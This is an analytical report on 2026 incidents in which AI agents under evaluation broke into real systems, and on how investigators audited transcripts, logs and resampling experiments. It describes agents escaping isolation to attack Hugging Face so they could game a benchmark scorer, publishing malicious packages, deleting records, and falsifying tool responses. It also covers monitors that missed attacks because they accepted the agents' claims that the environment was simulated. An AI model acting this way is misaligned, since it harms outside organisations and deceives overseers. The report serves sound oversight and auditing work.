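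After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered the researchers that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every observed trial, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also had a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Its answers were therefore poor evidence of what it would do, much as an agent's apology is poor evidence of why it acted.

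The models' reasoning often didn't help either. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, it often relied on a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues reject this inference because a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

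The simulation can't fully explain the behaviour seen in the follow-up, because Mythos 5 had behaved in the same way when the people were real. It still complicates the results, since a model that recognised the simulation was arguably right to treat the maintainer as fictional. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often, and they think the newer Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it suspected that someone was testing its alignment. The trials also can't establish how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI warned about this in August, stressing the small number of events and the very specific conditions.

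Willison found the incident "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled safeguards. AISI accepts that its design helped make the behaviour possible, but says it did not anticipate the extent or severity. It announced that evaluators would have to justify internet access instead of having it by default, and that its cyber ranges would get the fine-grained network controls it already used in its other evaluations. It also promised monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It was already auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. According to Anthropic, by October internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

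## The intrusion into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation

AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, but earlier in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached it without permission. They evaded the controls that isolated them, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and between 11 and 13 July broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for a way to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark that contained tasks no model had solved.

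According to OpenAI's technical report, the benchmark was ExploitGym. Some accounts mention CyberGym, a similar benchmark with many of the same tasks. The two names are easy to confuse because the agents took CyberGym files from Hugging Face and worked from an outside server that an unknown third party had labelled CyberGym.

OpenAI held the transcripts, and Hugging Face held the logs of the systems that the agents changed. For a week after the intrusion ended, neither company knew that the other had the rest of the evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

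### From the first notice to the reconstruction

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after it cut off the agents. On 27 July it published a detailed reconstruction, which it later corrected. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the reconstruction's summary at length. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add details.

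| Subject | Notice of 16 July | Reconstruction of 27 July, as corrected | Evidence for the later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Still under assessment | Added: access to five customer datasets and to metadata about searches | The agents' own log, matched with Hugging Face's platform logs |
| Internal data | Access to a limited set of datasets | Added: agents read one internal database; no writes and no bulk extraction found | For bulk extraction, network flow logs |
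| Credentials | Access to several | Added: agents read one object holding 136 keys; controls refused 84 other operations | The summaries name no specific log |
| Published software | Verified clean | Confirmed | Checksums of container images and packages |
| Source code | Not mentioned separately | Added: agents had write access; no unauthorised change shipped | A review of commits, branches and workflows |
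| Duration | Movement between clusters "over a weekend" | Narrowed: four and a half days in all, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face | Times of the recovered actions |

Hugging Face also narrowed its description of the five datasets. noze describes them as holding solutions to the benchmark challenges. Schneier quotes the corrected wording, in which their names and files "suggest a connection" to challenges and solutions. The weaker wording is better, because a file's name is evidence of its subject but not of whether it holds a correct answer.

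The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, but that total is not a count of things done to Hugging Face. Much of the evidence came from the agents' logs. Hugging Face retrieved some of these from the outside server while stopping the intrusion, then matched the entries with its own records. An entry without a matching platform record shows only that the agents attempted the action. The daily totals that noze gives also put 4,914 of the actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered production.

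The material was also hard to read. SANS, which trains security staff, describes events mixed with the agents' monologues and with benchmark code that looked like malware. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered once it could decode the agents' traffic. So when a search finds nothing, the relevant entries may still be there in a form the searcher couldn't read.

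### How far "no bulk extraction" goes

noze writes that network flow logs "rule out bulk extraction" from the internal database. Dubach reports a narrower finding, that Hugging Face found no bulk extraction and no database writes from the nodes it examined. An auditor should keep the narrower one.

Flow logs show the size of a transfer but not its contents. The finding therefore means that nobody saw a transfer large enough to call bulk on the nodes examined during the hours the logs cover. OpenAI counts 41 Hugging Face workers, the processes that handle datasets, on which agents executed code. An auditor would have to check that the examined nodes include every machine that hosted one of these workers. Small transfers can also stay below the threshold, and the agents did send out limited database results in separate files.

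OpenAI reports that agents also downloaded four private code repositories and a 731 MB private file from a user's account, and copied a 16 MB private archive to a public dataset in five encrypted parts. These files were stored outside the database, so this doesn't contradict the finding about the database. The agent that took the 731 MB file used a token forged with Hugging Face's own signing material. A search for large transfers out of the database would not have found that download, although a search of the platform's access log might have.

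A usable negative finding would list the nodes, the type of log, the hours covered, any gaps, and the size that counted as bulk. It should also mention that Hugging Face had rebuilt the compromised nodes by 16 July. Anything stored only on their disks is gone unless responders copied it first.

### METR's three visits

The most detailed account of OpenAI's half of the evidence comes from outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request each dataset. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public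 information.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated share of relevant agent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Not yet clear to the investigators | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Searches for signs of known intrusion steps | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Mainly a search for all ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board's address | Just over 90% |

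The early selection was good at finding agents that did the expected things, but it was weak because its search terms came from what OpenAI already knew, such as the vulnerabilities used and the names of Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could test the selection only because they had a second dataset, a copy of the message board with over 70,000 messages and files. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one.

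On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of them to an author. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and then 25% of a larger sample of about 300. Three out of 15 is consistent with a true share of 7% to 45%, so the small sample gave a poor estimate, but it was enough to show that most of the activity was missing. Wijk and colleagues reported this as a limitation on 7 August, and OpenAI collected the larger set.

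They repeated the test with the larger set and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. They attributed six more to an agent in the set but did not find the action, and they could not attribute the last one. The standard formula gives an interval of about 86% to 97% for 93 out of 100.

This test samples messages, and most of the transcripts were in the set because they mentioned the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would therefore probably be missing from both the messages and the transcripts. "Just over 90%" is the coverage of activity on the board, and the coverage of the whole intrusion is unknown.

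After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. After the second, they understood the kinds of messages and how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated the coordination was. With the additional transcripts, they could trace nearly any message to its author and work out who had assigned tasks to whom. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators also learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name, and that agents had falsified some tool responses, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed.

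### What the transcripts still could not establish

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain a tool response that an agent had tampered with. In one trial, a command that should have returned one word returned another, and the real command never ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, with the agents' preparations visible in the transcripts, but they could not rule out subtler cases. Once an agent has made such preparations, an auditor needs a record of its later actions from outside the machine it controlled.

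OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. This conflicts with METR's finding if those logs are the transcripts METR read. The statements are compatible if the monitors use a different log. They are also compatible if OpenAI means only attempts to rewrite earlier entries, because METR found no successful attempt to do that. OpenAI could settle this by publishing what its monitor received for one of the 96 runs alongside that run's transcript.

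The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, and none for individual actions. The investigators looked for tool responses that contained the real time, and assumed the steps between them were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 15:00 at step 160, step 130 would be timed at 14:30. A single command that ran for 50 minutes would make that estimate badly wrong. They checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls, and found it accurate in most cases.

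An estimated 3% to 4% of activity was lost when the agents' machines were reset, and some transcripts ended hours before the last message attributed to their agent. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, and agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it by then. The investigators saw no successful edits to the board, but they had no transcripts from those last days.

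Language models did most of the reading. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, missed a large amount of data for one draft chart, and described a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose. Hugging Face analyzed its logs with GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, after commercial models refused to process the attack data.

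Several matters were outside METR's scope altogether:

- the agents' use of message boards in training since May;
- the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July;
- any targets that had nothing to do with Hugging Face;
- the extent of the security damage, and how well OpenAI responded.

Both of METR's main datasets came from OpenAI. For some technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face, the investigators relied on the two companies' accounts.

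Some of the missing evidence may still exist. OpenAI told the investigators that its switch to a fresh server on 6 July had erased an earlier message board. But OpenAI also reports that it preserved the old server's storage when it took that server offline on 5 July. Both statements can be true, since the new server would have started empty. A later auditor should ask OpenAI for the preserved storage and check whether it contains the message board.

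### Files that an outside firm recovered

The agents stored their tools and stolen files in public repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, noticed two of these repositories during the intrusion and copied what it could. Its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* reports that it retrieved 510 of 547 catalogued objects, while its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports 510 of 544. The number missing is therefore 37 or 34, and only the catalogue could show which is correct.

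Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face decided what HiddenLayer copied, but the collection isn't completely independent, because Hugging Face hosted the repositories and had sent the same files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. HiddenLayer bases its confidence in the files' origin on how it collected them, and concedes that examining them cannot prove where they came from. It could not decrypt a significant portion of what it collected. The uploads cover less than nine hours, from 17:01:52 UTC on 11 July to 01:38:36 the next morning.

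HiddenLayer adds the contents of files, whereas a flow log might show only that a file of a certain size left a machine. One file contains 55 configuration objects from Hugging Face's production cluster, which is direct evidence that internal data reached a public page. Working credentials were also on public pages, and one for a cloud service remained valid for hours after an agent uploaded it. An auditor should therefore ask Hugging Face who else downloaded from these repositories, a question that would not come up in an audit limited to what the agents did.

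The files are much weaker evidence of who made them. HiddenLayer found repeated work and described a highly capable actor with limited memory and no coherent strategy. It listed several models running in parallel as one possible explanation. The transcripts show that hundreds of agents took part and that some assigned work to others. Much of the apparent forgetfulness was probably different agents doing the same job.

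### Matching the three sets of records

The first link between the two companies came on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another service. OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account in its own investigation.

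The three matches together are much stronger evidence of a connection than the matching credentials alone. Some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where two unrelated attackers could have found them. Two unrelated attackers would be much less likely to also share a server name and a storage account.

An auditor who had all three sets of records could match them as follows:

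1. Convert every time to UTC, and note how each source obtained it. Hugging Face's times come from logs, HiddenLayer's from uploads, and METR's from estimates.
2. Find events with an identifier that should occur only once, such as the creation of a named repository or the issue of a temporary credential. Compare credentials by checksum, so that the secrets themselves stay out of the audit file.
3. For each of these events, subtract the time in the transcript from the time in the affected system's log. The median difference estimates how far apart the clocks are, and the spread shows how much error to allow.
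4. Match the remaining events by content, but only within that margin.
5. Keep a list of whatever is left over on each side.

Suppose the two times for each of four events differ by 2, 3, 3 and 50 minutes. The clocks are probably about three minutes apart, and the 50-minute difference needs a separate explanation. The estimated time could be wrong, or the agent may have started a background program that acted later.

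Matching by content alone would produce false pairs, because agents copied tools from the message board and used them in many runs. HiddenLayer found one attack sent to six copies of the same service within six minutes, with identical output each time. Because a file's checksum identifies only the tool, the auditor also needs a time and a target to identify the event.

Wijk and colleagues found that many agents stopped at around 01:30 on 12 July, and HiddenLayer's last recorded upload came about eight minutes later. The uploads may have ended because the agents stopped, but the timing alone is not enough to confirm this either. Someone would have to find the two repositories' names in the transcripts of agents that stopped then.

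If an action appears in a transcript but not in Hugging Face's logs, the action may have failed, the log may have a gap, or an agent may have falsified the tool response. If an action appears only in the logs, the transcript may be missing or cut short, or someone else may have taken the action. The outcome of an unmatched action is unknown until the auditor determines which explanation applies.

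### When the sources disagree

OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working ones that morning. The larger figure may include credentials that the agent had not yet tested when it first posted to the board. A list of credential checksums with the time of each test would show whether the two accounts are consistent.

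Other findings depend on when someone checked. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. But OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal to change its code, and triggered an automated workflow, which ran. The proposal was later closed and its branch deleted, so nothing reached the released software. Dubach words Hugging Face's finding as no unauthorised change "that shipped", which fits both accounts. The audit table would list this as an observed effect that someone later reversed, and the workflow's log as the evidence to request.

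When Hugging Face's records and the transcripts disagree about what changed, the records should normally take precedence, provided they cover the relevant machines and hours. If neither settles the point, the auditor should keep both accounts and note the date of each version, because Hugging Face edited its reconstruction at least once after publication.

The sources also differ on why the agents did it. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI says much the same. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had a way to calculate the answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. Hugging Face's logs are consistent with both explanations, because an agent would open the same benchmark files for either purpose. The reasoning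 that the agents wrote before they acted is better evidence, and it favours Wijk and colleagues' explanation, although GPT-5.6 Sol selected most of the passages that the investigators read. In Dubach's terms, the agents' access to the five datasets is "confirmed", because named evidence supports it, while their motive is "assessed", because it is a named source's interpretation.

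## Anthropic's search and re-running of stored transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. It began searching stored transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made the incidents public on 30 July.

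In each test the agent had to find a flag in the network of a fictional company. According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Neither company knew it was open. The prompts also contained no limits on where the agent could look. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to evade controls to get out, these agents only had to find the open connection.

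Anthropic ended up searching three times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes the two later searches.

| When | What Anthropic searched | How | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet | An AI agent looked through them | Three incidents in six runs |
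| August | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A further scan | A fourth incident, in one run from January |
| By 9 September | About 481 million transcripts | A filter for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million that the filter picked out | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

### What each search could miss

The July search missed some transcripts because of how Anthropic chose what to read. It selected runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but the incidents happened in environments it had believed were closed. Anthropic found the missing transcripts only while gathering material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. The July report dated the earliest incidents to April, but the one it missed had happened three months earlier.

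The September search depended less on such beliefs, because it looked for signs of internet access in the transcripts themselves. It could fail in the collection of transcripts, the filter or the review.

The collection included everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, "many" of its non-cyber evaluations, training environments, and logs from subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. It may have left out some non-cyber evaluations, and it couldn't include runs that nobody stored, so the September result covers only the transcripts Anthropic searched. Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project during AISI's tests was surely of similar severity, but it isn't among the four incidents, presumably because those runs were AISI's. Anthropic assessed them separately in October.

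The filter looked for things like public IP addresses and web addresses, and it discarded about 98% of the transcripts. It could have discarded a transcript containing an incident if the agent had encoded the address, or if the harness had truncated a long tool response before storing it. A simple search at Hugging Face had similarly missed secrets because they were encoded.

Anthropic could test the filter by copying the transcripts of known incidents, writing the addresses in different ways, and counting how many copies get through. This would be a better test than reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts. If a reviewer read 3,000 of those and found no incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence limit, which would allow for up to 472,000 incidents among 472 million transcripts.

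The review could fail because Claude believed what the agent had written. Anthropic found this problem when it tested one of its standing monitors, which is separate from the September review, on the transcripts of the July incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the tool calls and responses, it flagged about 50%. But for the incident with the internal research model, the monitor needed the reasoning, because the harm was hard to recognise from the actions alone. It makes sense to run such a review both with and without the agent's reasoning, and to have a person read any transcripts where the results differ.

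If *c* is the chance that an incident is in the collection, *f* the chance that it passes the filter, and *r* the chance that the reviewer recognises it, the search finds it with probability

*c* × *f* × *r*.

If each of these were 90%, the search would find only 73% of incidents. Anthropic has some evidence about *f* and *r*, because the search found all four known incidents again. But the standard 95% interval for four successes out of four starts at 40%, and the four incidents were alike in that they all happened in environments from the same partner. The test also provides no evidence about *c*, because the transcripts of the known incidents were already in the collection.

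Such incidents are hard to find. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The agents had instructions to attack something, so most monitors also flag the attacks the agents were supposed to carry out.

Spot checks are likely to miss events this rare. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random 5% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a one in four chance of including any of the six affected runs.

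The wording "similar or worse severity" does not rule out less severe cases. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe, with minimal real-world impact, so they don't contradict the September statement. An auditor should therefore ask how many cases a search found at each level of severity, and who set the levels.

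METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. It did not state the number of transcripts, the dates or the search method. An auditor should record the result as "none found in an initial scan, coverage unknown", which is roughly what could be said of Anthropic in July. The same post shows how much a finding of "no evidence" depends on the available records. An outside attacker used a stolen key to spend about $600,000 of METR's free model credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because large volumes and odd errors were normal there, and partly because its usage dashboard did not show all users' rejected requests.

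### Two accounts of the damage

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected the activity. Hugging Face had detected its intruders through its own logs, but in these cases the first evidence was in the attacker's transcripts. The lack of outside complaints was therefore no evidence that the tests had stayed contained.

Anthropic's description of the effects changed between July and September:

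| Model | Account of 30 July | Account of September, as corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data | Added: downloaded user data in bulk, changed records, deleted a user account and read chat histories |
| Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used one security company's credentials to go further into its systems | Added: three versions of the package, and access to the company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors testing new packages |
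| Internal research model, one run | Compromised one company's application | Added: attempts on several systems, of which one succeeded; downloaded files and left a script for remote control |
| Early version of Opus 4.6, one run | Not yet found | Gained administrator access to an outside system, took more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information |

The deletion matters because nothing described in the July account of Opus 4.7 necessarily changed the company's database. A company whose data someone has read needs to warn its users and replace credentials. If someone has also deleted an account, the company also needs to find out whose it was and restore it from a backup.

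The published evidence for the deletion comes from the run. Anthropic places the deletion at actions 1911 and 1912 of the transcript. When researchers restored the run to a point near its end and questioned the model, it answered that its request had probably deleted a real user's record. The company's change history or a backup from before the run could confirm this.

Even those records might not show which agent was responsible. Opus 4.7 found a user called "ctf@example.com", and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left such entries. According to Irregular, models from several of its customers had mistaken the same real domain for their target. An auditor would have to match each change to a run by its time and network address. Opus 4.7 ended its attack when the service stopped responding, but that alone doesn't show whether an agent had broken the service, the company had shut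 it down, or it had failed for some other reason.

Anthropic also corrected the September report a day after publishing it. The first version stated that the malicious package was online for about 90 minutes and that the internal research model had been inside several neighbouring systems. Anthropic changed these to less than an hour and a single system. The July report had been right on both points. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published the package, is the best source for how long the package was online.

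### What the models believed

The accounts of what the models believed changed more than the accounts of the damage. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had "believed", "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to the more cautious August post, the models may have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep thinking they were in a simulation, and it was still unclear whether they had knowingly disregarded signs that they were not.

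In September Anthropic withdrew the claim. It said it should have avoided such strong statements about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, favouring interpretations that let them continue.

This reversal left the record of effects untouched, because the package was on a public registry whatever the model thought. In an audit of the Mythos 5 run, the entries could read as follows:

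- Observed effect: the package was publicly available for less than an hour. PyPI's records can confirm this.
- Statement in the transcript: at action 82 the model wrote that publishing to the real registry would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded that the internet it had reached was probably simulated. Anyone with the transcript can confirm that it wrote this.
- Inference: the model believed it. No record can confirm this directly, so the entry should name who drew the inference, when, and from what.

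In July Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious impact, but in September it was most concerned about Mythos 5. These statements are consistent when effects are judged separately from motives. The July ranking was about damage to an outside organisation, and the September one was about the model's conduct.

Anthropic's main evidence of bias came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool response from the run in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the responses as signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. This gap isn't a pure measure of bias, because the copies hadn't read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. A person given the same false assurance would also be slower to recognise a real website. But that assurance doesn't excuse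 the model's failure to run a systematic test of whether the internet was real in a session of more than 1,800 actions.

The models' answers depended on how the researchers questioned them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation to access the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given it, and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it had none. An auditor who stopped after the first question would have reported that the model sincerely but mistakenly believed it was authorised.

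The researchers also applied tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the translations can include made-up content.

### Resampling, step by step

A transcript records what a model did once. To find out what it tends to do in that situation, and which evidence makes a difference, Anthropic resampled the models from points in the stored transcripts. The procedure is:

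1. Choose a decision in the transcript. For Mythos 5, one was action 67, where it was about to commit to publishing the package.
2. Restore the transcript to that point. The model receives what it had in its context just before the decision, and nothing that came later.
3. Edit one piece of evidence, for instance by adding certificate details to a tool response so that a server looks real. Keep an unedited version as the control.
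4. Generate many continuations from each version. They differ because a model chooses its words with some randomness.
5. Have a grader label every continuation by the same rule, such as whether the model took an action outside the test. Anthropic used a language model for this.
6. Compare the rates. If the action occurs in *k* of *n* continuations with the edit and in *k*₀ of *n*₀ without it, the estimated effect of the edit is *k*/*n* − *k*₀/*n*₀.

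Re-running a transcript doesn't require repeating a real tool call. If the continuation is a single turn, the grader only has to read the request the model writes. In a longer continuation, the model needs a response to each request before it can go on, and in Anthropic's experiments another Claude model made up these responses. The original incidents happened because people wrongly thought a test was offline, so anyone who repeats this work should block outgoing connections and keep the network log as evidence that they were blocked.

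The table below gives the main results. The control is an unedited transcript except where stated.

| Model and edit | What the grader counted | Control | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: signs of a real server in a tool response | Action outside the test within five turns | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5: reminder of the permitted scope just before a harmful action | Stopping | 0% | 90% |
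| Internal research model: invented name in place of the real company's | Backing off within 10 actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal research model: inserted thought that the environment is real | Backing off within 10 actions | 14%, with a neutral thought inserted | 100% |
| Opus 4.7: registration record showing a years-old business | Acting on the real site | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7: banner forbidding access | Acting on the real site | 69% | 23% |

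When Mythos 5 saw signs of a real server, the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions changed little. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when the tool response explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

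The reminder of scope quickly became less effective. It stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the decision, but in 55% with one turn in between, 45% with two and 40% with three. Anthropic had suggested in July that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. These results make that less certain for long runs, since an instruction at the start would be hundreds of turns back by the time it mattered.

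Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on permission. It had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this did not change what it did. A banner forbidding access cut its activity by two thirds, and most of what remained was reading. A stronger note from the operator stopped the activity completely.

The internal research model shows how misleading a single run can be. In the original run, it recognised a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic gave this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when the researchers resampled from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

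Using an invented company name lowered the rate of stopping to zero, so the real name seems to have mattered. But even with the real name, the model continued in more than nine out of ten cases. Resampling measures how evidence changes the likelihood of an action. It can't establish why the model took a particular action, such as stopping in the original run, so that reason remains an inference.

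Inserting text can change behaviour whatever the text says. The neutral thought raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so 14% is the fair baseline for the thought about a real environment. Without such a control, the experiment would have slightly exaggerated the effect, and an experiment measuring a smaller effect could exaggerate it badly.

The detailed percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with a sample of 48 continuations per condition. Those for the scope reminder are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 replays. If there were 20, the fall from 90% to 40% is still clear, but the difference between 45% and 40% is only one replay.

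Rates from different experiments aren't comparable either. Starting from action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead on the next turn in about 77% of continuations in one experiment, but took an action outside the test within five turns in only about 45% in another. The graders evidently counted different things. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions and least confident in absolute rates, because people couldn't check every label.

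### Complete runs in a simulation

Resampling starts from a transcript in which the model has already done questionable things, which may partly explain what it does next. This is a particular problem when researchers give one model's transcript to another. Anthropic did this with its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and they generally behaved better than the models in the incidents. But when Opus 5 started from the point where the internal research model began to attack its neighbours, it held back less often than that model had.

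The researchers therefore also ran models from the beginning in an artificial environment. An automated auditor, a program driven by a language model, simulated the outside world. The task had no solution within its stated scope, and the researchers counted severely harmful actions, such as planting malicious software, faking an identity or breaking into somebody else's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. If each model had 150 runs, the 95% interval is about 75% to 87% for Mythos 5 and 24% to 39% for Opus 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both did clearly better than Mythos 5, but their rates are too close to rank one above the other.

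On the same test, the rate was 22% for Opus 4.7, the model that attacked a real company in four runs, and 12% for Sonnet 5. The two newest models therefore did better than Mythos 5 but were not the best in the group. A model's rank depends on the scenario. In a different set of simulated tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its closed environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

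These percentages do not measure how often the models would do harm in use, because the automated auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real work involves an impossible task with unclear permission. Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would give.

The environment was simulated, as in AISI's follow-up experiments, so a model that called it simulated was right. In every run where one of the three models did severe harm, it had described something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

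A model that is aware of a test can cause harm more often if it thinks that harm is acceptable in a simulation, or less often if it suspects that somebody is watching. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test accounts for the newer models' improvement.

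Anthropic has some experimental evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It trained a copy of Mythos 5, taken from partway through training, on a wider range of tasks that reward respecting limits. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the extra training also made the model better at recognising a test.

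cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company measures how often models recognise a test but not how much this changes what they do. In Anthropic's audits, the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. Those audits used other scenarios, so the figures can't correct the 31% and 33% above. A direct way to measure the effect would be to run the same scenario at several levels of realism and see how the rate of harmful actions changes.

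Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. Mythos 5 gave the same excuse on the real internet, which supports this recommendation. Good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence. Before these incidents, Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### What to keep for resampling

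A readable transcript may lack information needed for resampling. In the Mythos 5 run, the harness twice replaced earlier steps with a summary, at around actions 870 and 1690. When researchers asked the model about real-world impact, it almost never acknowledged any just before the second summary, but did so about 40% of the time just after it. A researcher who restored the full history at that point, instead of the summary the model had, could get a different result. The archive therefore needs the exact context at each step, along with the prompt, tool definitions, sampling settings and exact model version. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that differed from the released one, so recording only the public model name would not be enough.

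Redaction causes a similar problem. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript but keeps the others private to protect the organisations affected. Replacing a company's name with an invented one protects the company, but in the internal research model's run the name was the evidence that sometimes made the model stop. Someone therefore has to keep an unredacted copy under restricted access. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR's investigators wide access to transcripts for an initial eight weeks, including some transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

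## The Agent Flight Recorder and records that cannot be changed unnoticed

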